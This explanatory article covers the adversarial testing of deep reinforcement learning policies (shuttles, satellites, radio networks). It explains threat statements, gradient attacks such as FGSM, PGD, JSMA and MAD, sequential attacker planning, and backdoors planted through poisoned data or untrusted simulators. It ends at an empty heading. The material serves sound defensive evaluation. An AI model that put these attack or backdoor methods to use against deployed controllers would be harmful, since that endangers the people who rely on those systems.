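# Adversarial evaluation of deep reinforcement learning policies before high-stakes deployment

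## Learned decision policies and why ordinary testing misses their failures

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, the part that adjusts is a neural network. Training produces a *policy*, a function that maps what the program observes to the action it takes. Engineers have used the method to build policies that play Go and StarCraft, control robots and drive cars.

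Adversarial evaluation means trying to make a policy fail before anyone relies on it. The evaluator tampers with the policy's inputs, or trains an opponent to exploit its weaknesses, and records how much worse the policy performs. The policy under test, called the *victim*, stays fixed throughout the attack. Evaluators do this because a policy can score almost perfectly in ordinary tests and still have a failure that an attacker can trigger at will.

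### The decision loop

In a simple example, a driverless shuttle follows a truck along a private road and makes one decision per second. The *state* is the true situation, including the distance to the truck, the speed of each vehicle and the brake wear. The *observation* is the part of the state that the policy receives, such as a radar reading of the gap and how fast it is closing. The policy turns the observation into an *action* (accelerate, hold or brake), the vehicles move, and the loop starts again from the new state. Each step brings a *reward* of 1 point for a second of safe travel or minus 200 for a collision, which also ends the run. One run is an *episode*, which here lasts at most 100 seconds. The *return* is the total reward over the episode, so a shuttle that never crashes scores 100.

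Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, formally describe the reinforcement learning loop. At step t, the agent observes the state s_t, takes an action a_t, collects a reward r_t and arrives in the state s_{t+1}. This treats the state and the observation as the same thing, which no longer works if someone tampers with a sensor. Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*, separate the two and write o_t for what the policy receives. With no attack, o_t = s_t. Under attack, the policy receives a false o_t, but the environment still computes the next state from the true s_t and the policy's action, so the attacker can influence the environment only through the policy's actions.

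Training usually maximises a discounted version of the return, r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …, where the *discount* γ is a number a little below 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward 14 steps away counts for about half its undiscounted value, and a collision 40 steps away lowers the shuttle's discounted return by about 26 points instead of 200. An evaluator who reports the plain total is therefore measuring a somewhat different quantity from the one training maximised, and the two differ most for distant disasters.

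Real systems have the same parts, but more of them. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that has flown in orbit, where it points a 4.2 kg satellite by changing the speed of three spinning wheels. Once a second it reads 39 numbers, including the pointing error, the rotation rates and the wheel speeds at two consecutive moments, and outputs three torque commands. The reward is high within about 1° of the target and negative when the satellite drifts away. The discount factor is 0.95.

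The same satellite's controller could also earn a high return without flying safely. The team first trained it with no limit on turning speed, so a manoeuvre could score well in simulation and still exceed 20° per second, the rate at which the onboard safety system shuts the controller off. They then trained it further, with a penalty for fast rotation, before the main experiments.

### Four training algorithms

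Four algorithms recur in the research on attacks, and they differ in what the network learns to output.

DQN (deep Q-network) is a value-based method in which the network estimates the discounted return from taking each available action now and acting well afterwards. The policy picks the action with the highest estimate. Training uses stored past experience to move each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted best estimate at the next state. Because the policy has to compare all the actions, DQN suits short lists such as accelerate, hold and brake.

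A2C (advantage actor-critic) is a policy-based method. One network, the actor, outputs a probability for each action, and a second, the critic, estimates the expected return from the current state. Training makes an action more probable if it turns out better than the critic's estimate and less probable if it turns out worse. A2C handles both discrete actions and continuous ones, such as brake pressure.

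PPO (proximal policy optimization) keeps the actor and the critic but limits how far one round of training can move the policy. It reuses each batch of experience for several updates and removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%. The satellite controller was trained with a variant of PPO that used the 20% setting.

SAC (soft actor-critic) is mainly for continuous actions. Its critics estimate the value of an action in a state, as in DQN, and its actor learns to output actions with high estimated values. Its objective also rewards randomness, which keeps the policy trying different actions during training.

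What counts as a successful attack depends on whether the policy's actions are discrete or continuous. Bissey and colleagues note that any change of action counts when actions are discrete, but that the evaluator has to choose a threshold for the size of the change when they are continuous, because nearly every disturbance of the input changes the action slightly.

### Where such policies are in use or on trial

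Two companies report using reinforcement learning in systems already in operation. Waymo carries passengers in cars without a human driver, and its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in simulation as one part of how it trains its driving software. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) puts the distance its cars have covered at more than 200 million miles. In industrial control, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several reinforcement learning agents now directly run acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant in Saudi Arabia, with a detailed evaluation still under way. Yokogawa does not state that its algorithm uses a neural network, so the plant may not be an example of deep reinforcement learning.

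In aerospace, learned policies are at the trial stage. The satellite controller first took control on 30 October 2025, and the unsupervised experiments that followed were limited to 15 minutes each. Helsing (2025), a European defence company, reported that an agent trained by reinforcement learning against copies of itself (self-play) controlled a Gripen E fighter on two flights in May and June 2025. A safety pilot could take back control at any time. DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, has an AI agent flying a modified F-16 with a pilot in the cockpit, but DARPA did not specify in its announcement how the agent learned to fly. Aerospace America reported that on the first flight, the test pilot took off, handed control to the agent and took it back to land.

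In all of these cases, something outside the policy can overrule it or shut it off. Waymo has a separate onboard layer that checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and Yokogawa tied its agents into the plant's existing safety functions. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether to attack the policy alone or the policy together with its guard, which is closer to what people will depend on. Even with a guard, some attacks may succeed. The satellite's safety system compares telemetry, including raw sensor data, with fixed limits, so an attacker who falsified the gyroscope readings would presumably mislead both the policy and the guard, although the caps on wheel speed and torque would still hold.

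### Adversarial perturbations

An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to a network's input, small by some stated measure, that an attacker selects to cause a wrong output. Researchers first studied these changes in image classifiers and showed in 2017 that policies are also vulnerable to them. Ilahi and colleagues describe the typical perturbation as imperceptible. For the shuttle, a perturbation might make the radar read 12.4 metres when the true gap is 12.0.

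Simple arithmetic explains most of why such small changes are enough. Suppose one output of the network depends on n inputs with equal weight w, and the attacker may shift each input by at most ε, the *attack budget*. If the attacker shifts every input by ε in the harmful direction, the output moves by nwε. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, so they typically move it by only √n·wε. The attacker therefore moves the output √n times as far as random shifts typically do, which is about 6 times for the satellite's 39 inputs and 168 times for a game policy that reads 28,224 pixels. Neural networks are not linear, but for small changes they are often close enough to linear for the argument to apply.

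Testing with random sensor noise is therefore no substitute for testing against an attack. The satellite team added noise during training, with a spread 20% larger than they had measured on the hardware. This is a sound way to prepare for imperfect sensors, but it covers very little of what a deliberate attacker would try.

In traffic or combat, another agent can also make the victim fail through legal moves, without tampering with the victim's inputs.

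### Why errors compound

When a policy makes a mistake, it changes the state that its next observation comes from, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph is not affected on the next. If a false reading makes the shuttle accelerate for one second, the shuttle is still too close to the truck even if every later reading is accurate.

Suppose the shuttle makes a mistake with probability p in any one second, over T seconds. If each mistake spoiled only its own second, the expected number of bad seconds would be pT. If the first mistake spoiled everything after it, the expected number would be close to pT²/2, as long as pT is small. With p = 0.001 and T = 100, the same error rate per decision would produce 0.1 bad seconds in the first case and about 5 in the second, or about fifty times as many.

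The larger figure is a pessimistic limit, since policies often recover from mistakes. Bissey and colleagues point out that a changed action does not always lead to a different next state. During one of the satellite's manoeuvres, a wheel twice failed to respond to commands for several seconds. The simulator had not included this fault, but the controller still brought the satellite to within 1° of its target once the wheel responded. Recovery probably depends on whether training covered the states that the mistake leads to. Djebko and colleagues observe that neural networks tend to perform well between the cases they were trained on and badly outside that range, and an attacker has every reason to push the policy outside it.

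Compounding also limits what an evaluator can learn from recorded data. Waymo compares a test on recorded drives to stepping into a video replay, in which the other cars move but do not react to the tested car. A replay can show that the policy would have braked late, but the evaluator needs a simulator in which the surroundings react to see what would happen next. No one can undo the outcome on a real road, and a Waymo executive makes this point in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) by remarking that physical AI has no refresh button.

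### How an average can hide a failure

Suppose the shuttle's policy is excellent except in a narrow range of radar readings, around 12 metres, where it accelerates when it should brake. In ordinary traffic this causes a crash in one episode in 10,000. A crash 40 seconds into an episode gives a return of about −160, since the shuttle has collected 40 points and then loses 200.

| | Episodes that end in a crash | Average return |
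|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic, true long-run figure | 1 in 10,000 | 99.97 |
| Ordinary traffic, most likely result of a 1,000-episode test | none | 100 |
| Attacker who can shift the radar reading by half a metre | all | −160 |

In the last row, the truck is assumed to come within half a metre of the pocket at some point in every episode, which is plausible for a vehicle that follows trucks all day. The attacker then only has to wait for that moment and slightly change the reading.

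The policy crashes in about one of every 10,000 ordinary episodes, so a test of 1,000 episodes has a 90% chance of containing no crash. Reporting the worst episode instead of the average does not help, because without a crash the worst episode also scores 100. Even the exact long-run average is 99.97, close enough to 100 that the difference would look like a rounding error. An evaluator would need about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash, and might then reasonably record it as a one-in-10,000 event. That rate would be correct for ordinary traffic, where it depends on how often the trigger happens to occur, but badly wrong when an attacker can produce the trigger deliberately.

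### Three questions for an evaluator

The question "Is the policy safe?" is therefore too vague to test. An evaluator first needs to specify the return below which a run counts as a failure and what the attacker may do. There are then three separate questions to ask.

One working attack proves that an attacker can make the policy fail, and anyone can check this by running the attack again. A search that finds no attack is much weaker evidence that the policy is safe, since a better attacker might have succeeded. The policy's true worst-case return may also be lower than the lowest return the search found.

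Testing without an attacker estimates a policy's failure rate under the mix of conditions the test episodes came from. Estimating the rate of rare failures takes either very many episodes or special statistical methods.

Ruling out failure means showing that the policy withstands every permitted attack, including those nobody has thought of. Testing alone cannot show this when there are too many possible attacks to try them all. It requires a mathematical proof, or *certificate*, that bounds how far the policy's action or return can change under a stated attack budget.

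The first and third questions are logically the same question with the answers reversed, since failure is ruled out exactly when no permitted attack can cause it. They need different methods, however, because a search can prove only that the policy is vulnerable, and a certificate can prove only that it is not. If the search finds no attack and the attempted proof fails, the evaluator does not know whether the policy is vulnerable.

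For the shuttle with a half-metre budget, the answer to the first question is yes, the answer to the second is one episode in 10,000, and the answer to the third is no. Waymo's 200 million miles are evidence on the second question, and very substantial evidence for the cities where its cars drive. They have little bearing on what someone trying to make the cars fail could achieve.

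## Deciding what the attacker may do

An adversarial test has a trivial result if the attacker has no limits. Someone who can send the shuttle any radar reading at any moment will crash it, whatever policy is driving. The evaluator therefore starts by writing a *threat statement*, which lists what the attacker may change, how much and how often, what the attacker knows, and the attacker's goal, which defines a successful attack. The test results apply only to that threat statement, and changing one line of it can reverse them.

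### What the attacker changes

Ilahi and colleagues sort attacks by whether the attacker alters the state, action, model or reward in the learning loop. For testing a finished policy, a more practical set of targets to choose from is observations, actions, dynamics, other agents and training data.

Most research concerns false observations. They are the obvious choice when readings cross a network or come from sensors that outsiders can reach.

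*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies altered actions. The policy chooses a_t, but the environment executes a_t + δ_t, where no component of δ_t exceeds ε. One argument for letting the attacker alter actions is that they also change without an attacker, through control errors, outside disturbances and differences between the simulator and reality. For example, a shuttle with worn brakes slows less than the policy commands.

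Altering the dynamics means changing the physics, such as road friction or vehicle mass. This is worth testing when the evaluator doubts the simulator's accuracy. The threat model should include other agents if they share the environment with the policy. Tampering with training data is a separate case because the attacker finishes it before the evaluation begins.

A policy can in principle learn to discount a false observation, for example by comparing it with other inputs, but it can only compensate for an altered action at the next step. A poor score under action attacks may therefore be due as much to the machinery being controlled as to the policy.

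### What the attacker knows

In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the network's weights, while in a *black-box* attack, they can only watch or query the policy. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) objects that research on worst-case attacks relies on a very strong adversary, who knows the training details, has access to the policy's perception system and can run demanding computations while altering observations in real time.

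This objection treats knowledge and access together, but they should be considered separately. The evaluator can determine the attacker's access from the cables, radio links and locks in the actual installation. Knowledge is harder to limit because weights leak, vendors sell one policy to several customers, and an attacker without the weights can train a similar policy and transfer attacks from it. Extra knowledge never makes an attacker weaker, so assuming full knowledge of the policy is the cautious default.

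### Size, timing and goal

A *norm* is a rule for measuring the size of a change to many inputs at once. A bound on the maximum norm (L∞) limits the change to each input separately, which suits sensors that each have their own tolerance. A bound on the Euclidean norm (L2) limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to one input leaves less for the others. If a policy reads 160 inputs, an L∞ budget of ε permits an L2 change of up to √160·ε, or about 12.6ε. Reporting "ε = 0.1" is therefore incomplete without the norm and the units.

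Allowing an attack at every step gives the strongest attacker and the simplest search. Allowing attacks at only a few steps is often more realistic, but the evaluator then has to search over when to attack as well as what to change. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 steps out of 50.

The attacker's usual goal is to lower the return, which makes policies easy to compare. Forcing a chosen action is easier to check, since one step is enough, but the action may be harmless. A safety violation is the best goal when the reward does not fully describe what the operator cares about. For example, an attack that made the satellite's first controller turn too fast might have looked harmless if judged by return alone.

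### A completed threat statement

*ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy suitable for a worked example. It controls part of an open radio access network, a mobile network assembled from different vendors' software. At each step the policy reads eight measurements from each of the last 20 steps, 160 numbers in all, and picks one of two actions, one of which degrades service. The limits below are illustrative.

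| Choice | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Two of the eight measurements: received signal power and downlink signal-to-noise ratio | Phones report these, and an attacker can control phones |
| Knowledge | The policy's weights, but not future traffic | Other customers may own the same policy |
| Size | At most 0.5 standard deviations per reading, within the range the equipment can report | The change should pass as measurement error |
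| Timing | At most 3 false reports per 50-step episode | Frequent errors would prompt an inspection |
| Goal | A discounted return below −1, against about 0.17 with no attack | The operator considers this an outage |
| Out of scope | Executed actions, network software, training | Each needs its own statement |

The timing line allows the attacker more than it appears to. Each report stays in the policy's window for 20 steps, so false reports at steps 1, 21 and 41 corrupt every observation in the 50-step episode. One evaluator could call this an attack on 3 steps and another an attack on all 50, so the statement has to specify that the limit is on the number of reports.

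### Three criteria for realism

Bissey and colleagues, who work at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, propose three rough criteria for a realistic attack.

*Feasibility* means that the false observation must be a state the environment could produce. Checking each reading against its permitted range is not enough, because two readings can be plausible separately and impossible together. Feasibility also applies to only one moment at a time, so it allows a radar gap of 40 metres one second after a gap of 12 metres, even though that change is impossible. If the real system compares successive readings, the statement should also require consistency over time. If the system checks nothing, requiring feasibility makes the test too lenient, since a real attacker could send impossible values.

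In a *realistic perturbation*, the attacker changes only a known and preferably small subset of the inputs, so that the change could pass for an inaccurate or broken sensor. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), which includes tests on a TurtleBot3 robot, supports this restriction. It starts from the observation that real attackers control only some of a robot's inputs. They can put a printed pattern in front of the camera but cannot alter other readings.

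*Low severity* means that the attacker may make serious changes only rarely during an episode. A change is serious to roughly the extent that the false reading would alter what an expert operator does. The attacker may frequently make changes that an expert would ignore, such as falsely reporting the defences of an already captured node in CyberStrike, the team's network game. If the policy reacts to one of these, the reaction is hard to attribute to anything but a flaw in the policy.

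The difficulty is that somebody has to say what an expert would do, and Bissey and colleagues acknowledge that measuring severity generally requires more knowledge of the environment. Their experiments mostly avoid this problem by changing one component at one step, partly because the computation needed to simulate chains of attacks grows exponentially. This makes each attack easy to defend as realistic but probably understates what a patient attacker could achieve with several small changes.

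### The dispute over bounded budgets

Most published threat statements use a norm to limit the attacker. Korkmaz argues that a norm measures the wrong thing, because ordinary changes to an image can break a policy just as badly. She tested policies that play Atari games from the screen, comparing an optimised attack (the Carlini-Wagner method) with simple changes that need no information about the policy. She measured impact as the fall in score divided by the largest possible fall, so 0 means no effect and 1 means total collapse.

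| Game | Optimised attack | Brightness and contrast | Rotation by 1.4° to 5° | Shift by 1 or 2 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.982 | 0.966 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| JamesBond | 0.451 | 0.913 | 0.635 | 0.865 |
| Pong | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| Riverraid | 0.928 | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.935 |
| TimePilot | 0.567 | 0.663 | 0.581 | 0.623 |

In four games, the natural changes did about as much damage as the attack, and in JamesBond they apparently did more. They were also often less visible, at least by a measure designed to match human perception. On this measure, where lower means closer to the original, the brightness and contrast change in JamesBond scored 0.011 and the optimised attack scored 0.262.

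Korkmaz then tested policies trained with SA-DDQN and RADIAL, two methods designed to resist norm-bounded attacks. Raising the brightness by 3.1 to 20 made an adversarially trained policy's performance collapse almost completely but had a negligible effect on an ordinary policy. She concludes that adversarial training can make policies less robust to natural changes.

Her evidence for this is strong on brightness but mixed overall. When she applied the settings from the first experiment to BankHeist and Pong, nearly every policy collapsed, however it was trained, so most of those comparisons do not show which training method is more robust. The clearest exception is evidence against her claim, since blurring the screen in BankHeist had an impact of 0.003 on the SA-DDQN policy and 0.983 on the ordinary one.

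The first experiment is also limited because the Carlini-Wagner method searches for the smallest change that alters the policy's action, not the change that lowers the score the most. Its weak result in JamesBond therefore does not show that the worst attack of that size would lower the score less than a one-pixel shift does.

Some of the natural changes also fit inside a norm budget. Raising the brightness by 20 changes each pixel by at most 20, so an L∞ budget of 20 already includes it, and the policy's collapse shows that it was trained for too small a budget. But shifting the picture by one pixel can change a pixel at the edge of a bright object on a dark background by almost its full range. No small ε covers that, so Korkmaz is right that the norm has the wrong shape for this kind of change.

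The case for keeping bounded budgets is that they define an exact set of permitted attacks. An optimiser can search that set, two laboratories can use the same one, and a certificate can cover all of it. Passing a list of six natural changes shows only that the policy survives those six. Guarantees can also depend on a bound. Uddin and colleagues need a limit on the average size of the attacked observations to keep their guarantee finite. Korkmaz's experiments all use images, where pixel distances match human perception poorly, whereas half a metre of radar error has a clear physical meaning.

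A sensible evaluation includes both a budget that describes a deliberate attacker and a separate list of natural changes, with ranges, covering weather, wear and badly mounted cameras. Adding the list takes little work, since it requires no access to the policy's weights and no optimisation.

### Keeping the task solvable

A budget can also be too large to be informative. Suppose the attacker may make the shuttle's radar read 30 metres throughout the episode. If radar is the only way to see the truck, no policy can follow it safely, so a crash is no evidence that this policy is better or worse than another. If even the best policy adapted to an attack earns a return that counts as a failure, every policy fails the test.

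*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a narrow bridge. On open ground, the agent can still recover when an attacker hides nearly everything from it. On the bridge, the same interference makes crossing virtually impossible, even with unlimited training. A fixed ε is therefore too weak on open ground and too strong on the bridge.

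Their solution is to limit what the attack destroys. An attack is *α-reward-preserving* if, for every state and action,

Q_attack ≥ Q_worst + α(Q_clean − Q_worst)

Each Q is the highest expected discounted return that a policy adapted to the conditions can achieve from that point on. Q_clean is the value with no attack, Q_worst is the value under the most damaging attack in the budget, and Q_attack is the value under the attack being considered. If Q_clean is 100 and Q_worst is 0, then α = 0.6 permits only attacks under which some policy could still achieve at least 60. Setting α = 0 permits every attack in the budget, while α = 1 permits only attacks that do not reduce the return a well-adapted policy can expect.

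Schott and colleagues propose this for training. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, policies trained with α = 0.6 did better than policies trained against attacks of constant or random size, both with and without an attack. The experiments covered only observation attacks, with three training runs per setting.

The idea applies to evaluation, but the team's method of estimating it does not. The optimal returns are unknown in practice, so the method uses the returns of a reference policy instead. In the test on a fixed policy, that reference is the victim itself, so an evaluator who copied the method would discard attacks that hurt the victim too much, which are the ones worth finding.

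A better check is to train a fresh policy with the attack switched on throughout. If it reaches an acceptable return, the task is solvable and the victim's failure is informative. If it does not, the task may be impossible or the training may have been poor.

An attack that makes the task unsolvable still matters to the system's operator, because real attackers have no reason to leave the task solvable. The report should list the finding as a flaw in the shuttle, which needs a second sensor, rather than include it in the policy's score.

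### Backdoors from training

The example statement put training out of scope, which is risky for a policy bought from a vendor. Uddin and colleagues point out that network operators often cannot afford to train such policies themselves, and a malicious vendor could sell one with a *backdoor*. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) defines a backdoored policy as one that acts almost exactly like a clean policy on normal inputs but switches to the attacker's chosen behaviour when a *trigger* is present, such as a 3×3 patch of pixels in one corner of the screen.

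An attacker can plant a backdoor by corrupting recorded training data. *UBA-ORL* (2026) describes an earlier attack, BAFFLE, that adds the trigger to some of the recorded observations, replaces the actions taken there with bad ones and raises the recorded rewards. Because training favours actions that appear to lead to high rewards, the policy learns to take the bad action whenever the trigger appears.

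*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker does not need to alter the rewards. In the paper's Daze attack, the attacker supplies the simulator, which adds the trigger to the policy's observations on about 1% of steps. If the policy responds with the attacker's target action, the simulator ignores that action and lets the policy carry on as normal. If it responds with anything else, the simulator executes random actions for several steps. This usually lowers the return, so the policy learns to obey the trigger. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any policy that is optimal in the corrupted simulator always obeys the trigger and is also optimal in the uncorrupted task.

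On three simulated robot tasks, the poisoned policies took the target action in 92% to 98% of triggered states. Without the trigger, their returns were close to those of unpoisoned policies, at 1,628 against 1,736 on HalfCheetah and 2,322 against 2,085 on Hopper. The Hopper difference was within the variation between training runs. The trigger in these tasks was an artificial flag added to the input, so the results show that the policies learned the backdoor, but not that it would escape notice. The team also transferred poisoned policies to real robots. With the trigger in view, one robot accelerated into a crossing and crashed, and another turned sharply and dropped the ball it was carrying.

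Measuring clean return cannot reveal a backdoor designed to preserve it. Searching for attacks near normal observations may also fail, because the trigger can lie outside the normal data. Rathbun and colleagues require triggered states to lie entirely outside the set of normal states. Uddin and colleagues similarly argue that, because network measurements are strongly correlated, normal data varies mainly along a few directions (they use 20 of the 160), and a trigger can lie in the others. Near normal observations, the backdoored policy behaves like a clean one, so the gradients there need not lead an optimiser towards the trigger.

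The budget can also exclude the trigger. A 3×3 patch may change nine pixels by their full range, which exceeds any small L∞ limit even though the patch covers little of the image. Trying every patch is infeasible, since nine pixels with 256 levels each allow about 5 × 10²¹ patterns in a single position. Some triggers also span several steps. *BehaviorGuard* gives the example of a particular four-step sequence of actions, which a search that alters one step at a time cannot reproduce. A thorough search could find a trigger that fits the budget and works in a single step, but an attacker has little reason to choose one.

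Filtering the inputs helps in some cases. Uddin and colleagues remove everything outside the directions of normal variation before passing the input to the policy. This fully restored the return against four kinds of backdoor whose triggers they had built to lie outside those directions. When the triggers overlapped with normal variation, the filter recovered at most 22% of the lost return for three of the four. A neural network trained only on normal data to reconstruct its input recovered at least 94% for all four. Both filters need trustworthy normal data, which a malicious simulator cannot provide.

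As an immediate precaution, Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators with inspectable code, but warn that inspection can miss things. Inspecting the simulator would not help if an attacker edited the finished network, which *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) notes is possible without any training data. A threat statement that leaves training out of scope should therefore record who trained the policy, in which simulator and on what data, and how the evaluator knows that the tested weights came from that training. Without that record, the statement should include the assumption, behind every result, that the supplier is honest.

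## Building attacks on what the policy observes

A threat statement defines a set of permitted false observations, usually too many to try one by one. The evaluator has to find the most damaging ones, and a weak search makes the policy look safer than it is. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) reports attacks on a policy controlling Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The policy earned an average return of 5,687 without an attack, 5,261 under random noise within the budget, and −2,580 under the most damaging attack tested with the same budget.

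### One gradient step: FGSM

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest optimised attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published it in 2015 for image classifiers, and Huang and colleagues turned it on policies in 2017. The attacker first picks a quantity J to raise, such as the probability that the policy does *not* take its usual action. The gradient ∇J lists how fast J changes as each input changes. The false observation is then

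õ = s + ε · sign(∇J(s))

so every input moves by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises J.

Suppose the truck is 11.6 metres ahead and the shuttle's policy scores braking 0.6 higher than accelerating. Raising the gap reading by a metre would cut that lead by 0.9, and raising the closing speed reading by 1 m/s would add 0.5 to it. With a budget of 0.5 on each reading, FGSM raises the gap reading to 12.1 metres and lowers the closing speed reading by 0.5 m/s. The lead falls by 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70, to −0.10, so the shuttle accelerates.

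### Many small steps: PGD

FGSM uses the slope at the true observation for the whole move, although the slope may change along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size η and recomputes the gradient after each one:

õ_{k+1} = Proj[õ_k + η · sign(∇J(õ_k))]

Proj returns the observation to the permitted set if a step has left it. With an L∞ budget, this means clipping each reading to within ε of its true value. Sun and colleagues used 30 steps of ε/10 against defended Atari policies, enough to cross the permitted range one and a half times. The evaluator should keep adding steps until the attack stops getting stronger. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) ran this check on their most robust Atari policies and found that 50 steps did no more damage than 10.

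Continuous actions need a different J, since there is no single usual action to make less likely. The same paper proposes the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, which looks for the observation that maximises

(π(s) − π(õ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (π(s) − π(õ))

Here π(s) is the policy's average action and Σ describes how much its actions vary at random, so a shift counts for more in an action component that normally varies little. When õ = s, the difference is zero, which is its minimum, so the gradient there is also zero. FGSM started from the true observation therefore changes nothing, and an evaluator who overlooks this would record any policy as perfectly robust. Starting PGD from a random point in the permitted set avoids the problem. Zhang and colleagues instead add random noise to the steps.

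### Changing only a few inputs: JSMA

FGSM and PGD normally change every input a little. Some threat statements instead allow large changes to a few inputs, because an attacker may control, say, two sensors out of forty. If the statement specifies which sensors, the evaluator can run PGD on them alone. If it specifies only how many, the evaluator also needs a method for choosing which inputs to change.

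The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes this choice greedily. The attacker picks a target action t and computes the derivative of every action's score F_j with respect to every input x_i. Input i then gets the score

S_i = (∂F_t/∂x_i) · |Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i|

provided that raising x_i raises the target's score and lowers the total for the other actions. Otherwise S_i = 0. If raising the gap reading adds 0.5 to the score for accelerating and takes 0.4 from the others, it gets 0.20. A wheel-speed reading that adds 0.6 to accelerating but also adds 0.1 to the others gets zero. The attacker makes a large change to the top-scoring input, recomputes all the derivatives, and repeats until the policy takes the target action or the allowance runs out. The original version picks inputs in pairs, and a mirrored rule covers lowering an input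 instead of raising it.

Choosing inputs greedily, as JSMA does, can miss a combination that works only when its inputs are perturbed together. The satellite controller has 39 inputs, so there are only 9,139 ways to pick three, and an evaluator could run PGD on each instead of using JSMA. For a game policy that observes 28,224 pixels, there are about 3.7 trillion ways, which makes greedy selection hard to avoid.

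### Choosing the moment

When the statement also limits how often the attacker may act, the attacker needs a rule for when. Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the gap between the policy's most and least likely actions:

c(s) = max_a π(a|s) − min_a π(a|s)

They attacked only when c(s) exceeded a threshold, reasoning that changing an action does little damage when the policy is nearly indifferent between actions. On Atari games, attacking about a quarter of the steps this way did about as much damage as attacking every step. Their second attack used a generative model to predict future states and planned a series of false observations that would lead the victim to a chosen state.

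The gap measures how strongly the policy prefers one action over another, which is an imperfect guide to how much the choice matters. With DQN the gap at least comes from estimated returns, but with PPO it reflects only how strongly training favoured one action over another, and a policy can have a strong preference even when the choice hardly matters.

### Why the biggest change of action can be the wrong attack

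The attacks so far consider one step at a time. Two steps are enough to show what this can miss.

The shuttle comes to a junction. The side road is slow but safe and always gives a return of 60. The main road leads to a merge, where braking gives 100 and accelerating gives −160. Without an attack, the policy takes the main road with probability 0.8 and brakes at the merge with probability 0.95. The expected return at the merge is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 160 = 87, and the expected return for the whole trip is 0.8 × 87 + 0.2 × 60 = 81.6.

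With its budget, the attacker can lower the chance of braking at the merge to 0.5, which makes the merge worth −30. At the junction, it can use false readings to move the chance of taking the main road anywhere between 0.4 and 1.0. We assume the attacker always attacks at the merge if the shuttle gets there.

| What the attacker does at the junction | Chance of main road | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
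| Changes the policy's behaviour as much as possible | 0.4 | 24 |
| Nothing | 0.8 | −12 |
| Makes the policy's usual choice certain | 1.0 | −30 |

The MAD attack selects the first row because moving from 0.8 to 0.4 is the biggest change available. This steers the shuttle away from the trap, so it does less harm than leaving the junction alone. The worst attack strengthens a choice the policy was already likely to make, which would look harmless to anyone inspecting that step alone. An attack that pushes the policy towards actions with low estimated value also fails here. Its estimate for the main road is 87 because it doesn't account for interference at the merge, so it pushes the shuttle onto the side road.

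Sun and colleagues prove that four families of attack can miss the worst case even when the attacker follows the attack's rule perfectly, and they construct a small counterexample for each. The attacks make the best action less likely, make the worst action more likely, minimise the estimated value of the action, or maximise the change in behaviour.

### The attacker's own decision process

To plan ahead, the attacker can treat the attack as a reinforcement learning problem. The victim is fixed, so from the attacker's side it is just another part of the environment. At each step the attacker sees the true state s and chooses a false observation õ from the permitted set B(s). The victim acts on õ, the environment moves on, and the attacker receives minus the victim's reward. The lowest expected return an attacker can force from state s then satisfies

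V(s) = min_{õ∈B(s)} Σ_a π(a|õ) Σ_{s′} p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

where p(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that applying this equation over and over, from any starting guess, converges to the true worst case. At the junction, with γ = 1, one pass gives V(merge) = −30. The attacker then compares −30 for the main road with 60 for the side road and makes the main road certain.

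This works only if the attacker's state contains everything that affects what happens next. The equation applies to a victim that acts on the current observation alone. The radio network policy reads the last 20 steps, so the attacker's state must include the false reports still in that window. If the attacker is limited to three false reports per episode, its state must also include the number remaining, and if readings must change smoothly, it must include the previous false reading. With the count included, the attacker also learns when to send false reports and needs no separate timing rule.

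An attacker who plans ahead can defeat even a policy that has no neural network. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, solved a small grid world exactly and stored the best action for each cell in a table. An attacker who could shift the observed position by one cell made this policy walk into a trap repeatedly. Since the policy was a table, making a network less sensitive to small input changes would not have helped. A policy with a small memory, computed for that particular attacker, avoided almost all of the damage.

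### Robust SARSA

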